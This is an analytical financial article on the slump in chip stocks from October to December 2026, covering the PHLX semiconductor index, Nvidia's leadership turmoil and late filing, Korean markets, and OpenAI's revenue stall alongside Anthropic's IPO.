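Chip shares recovered about two-thirds of their losses by early October, then fell further than they had in July. On 20 November the chip index closed 42.5% below its June record. Chipmakers' revenue grew quickly throughout, and Nvidia's doubled from a year earlier.

### A recovery that stopped short of June

The chip index closed at 13,217.82 on 6 October, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). That was still 9.7% below its 22 June record. The index then fell 15.7% over eight straight sessions, its longest losing run since October 2008. The S&P 500 fell only 1.6% between 6 and 19 October.

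| Date | Chip index at the close | Compared with its record |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June (record) | 14,634.72 | – |
| 29 July (July's low, estimated) | about 10,400 | −29% |
| 6 October | 13,217.82 | −10% |
| 16 October | 11,137.29 | −24% |
| 30 October | 10,688.80 | −27% |
| 5 November | about 9,011 | −38% |
| 20 November | 8,408.59 | −43% |
| 2 December | 9,626.80 | −34% |
| 3 December | 10,002.29 | −32% |
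| 4 December | 9,362.48 | −36% |

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index almost certainly fell 12.25% on 5 November, the figure given in both International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026) and Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (2026). EconoTimes' *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index Outpaces U.S. Stocks With 6.8% Gain* (2026) put the fall at 11.48% the next morning, but that looks like a reading from shortly before the close, whereas Ehsan works from closing levels. The index had closed at 10,268.65 the day before, so a 12.25% fall took it to about 9,011, below July's lowest close.

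Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, calculated that the index lost 15.36% in October and 11.70% in November. It had last fallen more than 10% in two consecutive months in the autumn of 2008. On 4 December it was still up 32% for 2026 because of its large gains before July. It would have to gain 56% from there to return to its June record.

The index swung more in November than its total for the month suggests. Its three worst sessions (5, 20 and 24 November) compound to a loss of 28%, so it must have gained about 22% over the month's other sessions.

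### The October fall

October's losses are the hardest to explain because, as in July, the selling continued despite good results from TSMC. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index drops 3.6% to its lowest level* (2026) noted on 15 October that TSMC had just reported 41% revenue growth and attributed it to demand for AI.

The best lead is CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to build data centres and rents out the Nvidia processors inside them. Its shares had just dropped 15%, and bondholders were selling its debt, according to a headline on the same site. When a company's bonds fall in price, their yield rises, and the company has to offer close to that yield on new debt. A company that buys processors with borrowed money may then order fewer. CoreWeave is small compared with Microsoft or Amazon, but its bonds are a good guide to whether lenders still want to fund data centres.

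Most of the evidence for a link is that the dates fit. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates on 16 September, three weeks before the slide began. The IMF repeated its warning about AI profits in October but did not say this was why chip shares were falling.

On 30 October the index fell more than 7% and Intel fell 28%, according to a headline linked from 每日经济新闻's *美股半导体板块盘中普遍下跌，费城半导体指数跌4.29%* (2026). Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had disappointed investors at about the same time. Before that day's fall, the index was at about 11,500, slightly above its level on 16 October. Almost all of October's loss therefore came from the eight-session slide and the fall on 30 October.

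### The elections and the data centres

The United States held midterm elections on 3 November. Two days later the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Dow 3.4%, erasing their gains since the vote. EconoTimes reported that market coverage attributed the falls to worries about data-centre policy and AI valuations, but had not shown that the election was the only cause.

Rules that delay data centres would hurt chipmakers even if no hyperscaler lost faith in AI. A company can't use processors until it has a building and a power supply for them, so it may postpone its orders. *코스피 5천선 아슬아슬⋯상장사 3곳 중 1곳 '올해 최저가'* (김, 2026) quoted Lee Jae-won of Yuanta Securities, who agreed that the risk of such delays had grown but thought investors were pricing in a worst case that had not happened.

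This fall was much broader than July's. On the worst days of July, most non-chip shares in the S&P 500 rose. This time, if chip companies made up about a fifth of the index and fell 12%, they took roughly 2.4 percentage points off it, and the other four-fifths must have fallen about 2.5% on average.

### Nvidia loses its chief executive, briefly

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive around 12 November. Nvidia's shares fell 4.34% while AMD and Broadcom rose more than 5%, according to headlines linked from 每日经济新闻. At first, investors evidently saw his departure as a problem for Nvidia and an opportunity for its rivals.

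By Monday 16 November investors were less selective, and the chip index fell more than 5%. 성 (2026), in *코스피, 9개월여 만에 '5000피' 붕괴⋯'4960선' 후퇴*, reported that doubts about Nvidia's management had raised worries about how AI companies would finance themselves. The connection is reasonable, since Nvidia had promised up to $105 billion to support OpenAI's data centre in Ohio. Around this time SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, also lowered its forecasts for AI computing demand and capital spending.

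On Friday 20 November the index fell another 10.73% (황, 2026, *코스피 5000선 붕괴⋯美 반도체주 폭락에 '검은 월요일' 오나*). Nvidia lost 14%, Micron nearly 14% and Sandisk 16%. The S&P 500 and the Dow were by then more than 10% below their highs, and the Nasdaq Composite had lost all its gains for the year. *美 기술주 폭락에 한국 증시 직격탄…코스피 4700선 턱걸이* (송, 2026) cited doubts about returns on AI investment and uncertainty over American interest rates. Both worries were months old, so they don't explain why the crash came that day.

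Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November. Nvidia's shares rose 31% and the chip index rose 14.03%. On Tuesday the index fell 7.88%, losing 64% of the points it had gained. *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* (Ehsan, 2026) found only two similar reversals since 1994, in March 2020 and April 2025.

Nvidia's 31% rise accounts for little of Monday's jump. The chip fund SOXX had about 6% of its money in Nvidia in early December. At that weight, Nvidia added about 2 percentage points to the fund's 13.63% gain, so the other holdings must have risen about 12% on average. Huang's return can hardly have made Nvidia's rivals 12% more valuable. More likely, many investors had sold chip shares or bet against them the week before and were hurrying to buy them back.

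Nvidia's shares lost just over a quarter of their value in November, more than in any month since April 2022, and finished at $152.55. They had ended October at about $205, slightly above their late-June price, so they had already recovered their losses from July's sell-off. Marvell lost 26% in November. Broadcom, which also designs AI chips, lost less than 1%, which suggests that investors had not lost faith in AI spending in general.

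### Seoul

The KOSPI fell 11% over 5 and 6 November, and the exchange used its circuit breaker again on the 6th. KOSPI companies had lost 44% of their market value, or 3,275 trillion won, since the peak, and Samsung and SK Hynix were back at their April prices, according to 파이낸셜뉴스's *66개종목 연중 최저가·코스피 이틀간 11% 폭락…숫자로 본 증시급락(종합)* (2026).

On 17 November the KOSPI closed below 5,000 for the first time since February. Investors' message boards were gloomy, whereas in the summer people had talked of the index reaching 10,000 (김, 2026, *‘1만피’를 말했던 지난 여름…“입맛이 없다” 한숨 섞이는 종토방*). The lowest close came on 25 November (윤, 2026, *코스피, 6% 급락 '4600선' 후퇴⋯하루 만에 급등분 반납*).

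| | June record | July's lowest close | 25 November | 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KOSPI | 9,114.55 | 5,593.56 | 4,697.51 | 5,241.55 |
| SK Hynix (won) | 2,919,000 | about 1,350,000 | 1,030,000 | 1,253,000 |
| Samsung Electronics (won) | – | – | 170,700 | 188,000 |

At its November low, the KOSPI was 48% below its record, compared with a 54.5% fall in the 2008 financial crisis. It was also 16% below its lowest close in July. SK Hynix shares were down 65% from their record. The company's American securities closed at $103.57 on 20 November, 30% below their July offer price of $149.

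The two memory makers account for less of this fall than of July's. By 20 November, according to Hana Securities figures that 황 quoted, 81% of KOSPI 200 companies were at least 40% below their highs, and 61% had lost at least half their value. In the 2008 crisis those proportions reached 88% and 85%. Foreign investors had sold steadily since May, and their net sales came to 4.3% of the market's value, compared with 4.4% in 2008.

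SK Hynix seems to have been one of the main buyers of its own shares. Korean statistics group non-financial companies as "other corporations", normally a minor category. These companies bought a net 866 billion won of shares on 1 December, and 성 (2026), in *코스피, 외인 '사자' 4거래일 연속 상승⋯'5300선' 턱밑 마감*, attributed most of that to SK Hynix's buyback. On 4 December they bought 939 billion won, almost as much as foreigners sold, but the KOSPI still fell 5%.

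### Revenue kept growing

Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to 25 October was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026). Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of that. The company expected revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, a rise of 12%.

Other suppliers also did well. Marvell's revenue rose 52% to $3.16 billion, and it forecast $3.9 billion for the next quarter. The equipment maker Lam Research took in $8.2 billion and expected $8.6 billion. Chipmakers order equipment long before a new factory produces anything, so Lam's forecast suggests that its customers had not yet cut their building plans.

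The hyperscalers' third-quarter results were more mixed. Cloud revenue grew faster, but Alphabet's free cash flow was negative. The four largest hyperscalers were still on course to spend about $725 billion in 2026, so SemiAnalysis's lower forecast was about later years, like most of the bad news about AI spending.

Chip shares became much cheaper relative to profits as prices fell and revenue rose. In June the chip index traded at 26 times expected profit. If analysts' forecasts had not changed since, the 36% fall from the record would have brought the ratio down to about 17, below the ten-year average of 19. Any increase in the forecasts would make the ratio lower. On the same assumption, Nvidia traded at about 14 times expected profit at the end of November, down from 18 in June.

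Higher interest rates can explain only part of the fall from 26 to 17 times profit. The fall implies that the gap between the return investors require and the profit growth they expect widened by about 2 percentage points, whereas the Federal Reserve normally raises rates by a quarter of a point at a time. Investors must also have expected slower profit growth or trusted the forecasts less.

Nvidia gave them a particular reason for distrust on 4 December, when it confirmed that it would file its quarterly report late and disclosed a material weakness in its financial controls, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026). Senior managers had not reported relationships that its conflict-of-interest rules required them to report. A material weakness means that a serious error in the accounts could go unnoticed, but nothing so far suggests that the $115.8 billion is wrong. Nvidia expected to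 file the report by 9 December.

### Would the memory shortage end early?

In July, the optimistic case for memory chips depended on the shortage lasting through 2027. In late November the French bank BNP Paribas questioned this. It downgraded Micron because delays to data centres might reduce demand and bring it into balance with supply sooner than expected, according to 윤. Prices would then start to fall sooner too. Micron's shares fell 11% on 24 November, and the next day SK Hynix fell 11% and Samsung nearly 10%.

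The argument holds even if the hyperscalers eventually build everything they have planned. Suppose memory makers can supply 100 units next year and customers want 120. Prices rise because some customers must go without. If construction delays push 25 units of that demand into the following year, customers want only 95, and the shortage is over for now. New factories may have opened by the time the postponed orders arrive.

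Lee at Yuanta disagreed. He saw no evidence of damage to existing supply contracts or memory profits, and thought that share prices reflected a possible slowdown after 2028. Kim Sun-woo of Meritz Securities said on about 6 November that Samsung and SK Hynix had reached the lowest valuations in their history, and Park Jun-young of Hanwha Investment & Securities thought they were near the bottom. Park's view has held up fairly well so far. SK Hynix had already traded at just over a million won in that session, and it was still above that level on 25 November and about a fifth above it on 4 December.

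The KOSPI had kept falling in July despite low valuations, though. Supply contracts offer better protection if they commit customers to buy on a fixed schedule, even if their buildings aren't ready.

### OpenAI stalls while Anthropic rises

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Annualized revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so the company was taking in a little over $4 billion a month. The annualized figure had hardly changed in two months and was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal fourth-quarter target, which must have been a little over $60 billion.

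Reports attributed the shortfall to a muted response to GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model, and to competition from Anthropic. GPT-6.2 was still one of the strongest models on sale, and both companies' models were much better than those they had offered in July. But a better model does not guarantee more revenue when a rival's model has improved as much.

The shortfall of about $12 billion a year is small next to what suppliers were earning. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in one quarter was more than twice OpenAI's revenue in a year. That gap also worried investors, because someone eventually has to earn enough from AI to pay for the chips, and OpenAI had made some of the largest spending commitments. Lee Kyoung-min of Daishin Securities warned that if OpenAI's sales stayed flat, it might cut data-centre investment, which would reduce demand for processors and memory (윤, 2026, *'전강후약' 코스피, 5% 급락해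 5200선 후퇴⋯외인 1조 '팔자'*).

Investors in Seoul reacted first. On Friday 4 December the KOSPI opened 1.8% higher and closed 5% lower, with Samsung and SK Hynix each down more than 6%. In New York, the chip index then fell 6.4%, having closed above 10,000 the day before for the first time in three weeks. Oracle, a large supplier of computing to OpenAI, fell to its lowest price in more than three years. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) attributed the drop mainly to Nvidia's late filing, and Nvidia did fall 7.8%. But the Korean market had apparently closed before news of the filing came out, so the large fall in Seoul is the better measure of the OpenAI report's own effect.

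Most shares outside technology held up better that day, and five of the eleven sectors in the S&P 500 did not fall. The pattern was closer to July's than to 5 November's. The S&P 500 was then down 2.7% from the end of June, the Dow 3% and the chip index 34%.

Anthropic's shares rose more than 4% to a record on the same Friday, their seventh gain in a row. The company had gone public in the second half of November. On 24 November it was worth about $1.06 trillion, at roughly $80 a share, according to a headline linked from 每日经济新闻.

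If customers are moving from OpenAI to Anthropic, total demand for chips need not fall, because Anthropic also needs chips to run its models. Companies that have tied themselves to OpenAI would lose out, including Oracle and, through its guarantee, Nvidia. That fits Oracle's fall, but it doesn't explain why Arm lost more than 10% and Intel more than 7%. Either investors expected the whole industry to spend less, or they sold chip shares without checking which companies' customers were in trouble.

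SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with both companies, fell more than 4% that day. Elon Musk had acknowledged in late November that SpaceX's AI research was behind and that the company earned more from renting out computing capacity than from developing Grok, according to another headline in 每日经济新闻.

### Who could still raise money

Investors were still willing to fund AI companies in November. They reportedly asked for about six times as many Anthropic shares as were on offer, a week after the chip index had lost 12% in a day. The very large share sales by SpaceX and SK Hynix had also happened around the time of a slump in chip shares, but when Anthropic sold its shares, the chip index had already been falling for more than a month.

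CoreWeave's position was weaker, though lenders and investors had not abandoned it. At the end of November it was seeking to raise $4.3 billion, which reportedly eased fears about the finances of AI infrastructure companies and helped chip shares recover. Micron rose 6.7% and Western Digital 10%. CoreWeave had become important enough to the industry that its fundraising plans could move Micron's shares by several per cent. By Friday 4 December CoreWeave's own shares were falling sharply again.

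Borrowing was also getting more expensive. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was 5.02% on 4 December, and companies pay more than the government to borrow. Futures prices that day implied a 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates again at its meeting on 8 and 9 December, even though the economy had lost 6,000 jobs in November. OpenAI, which was considering a flotation of its own, would have to raise money from investors while its sales were flat and its main rival's shares were at a record high.
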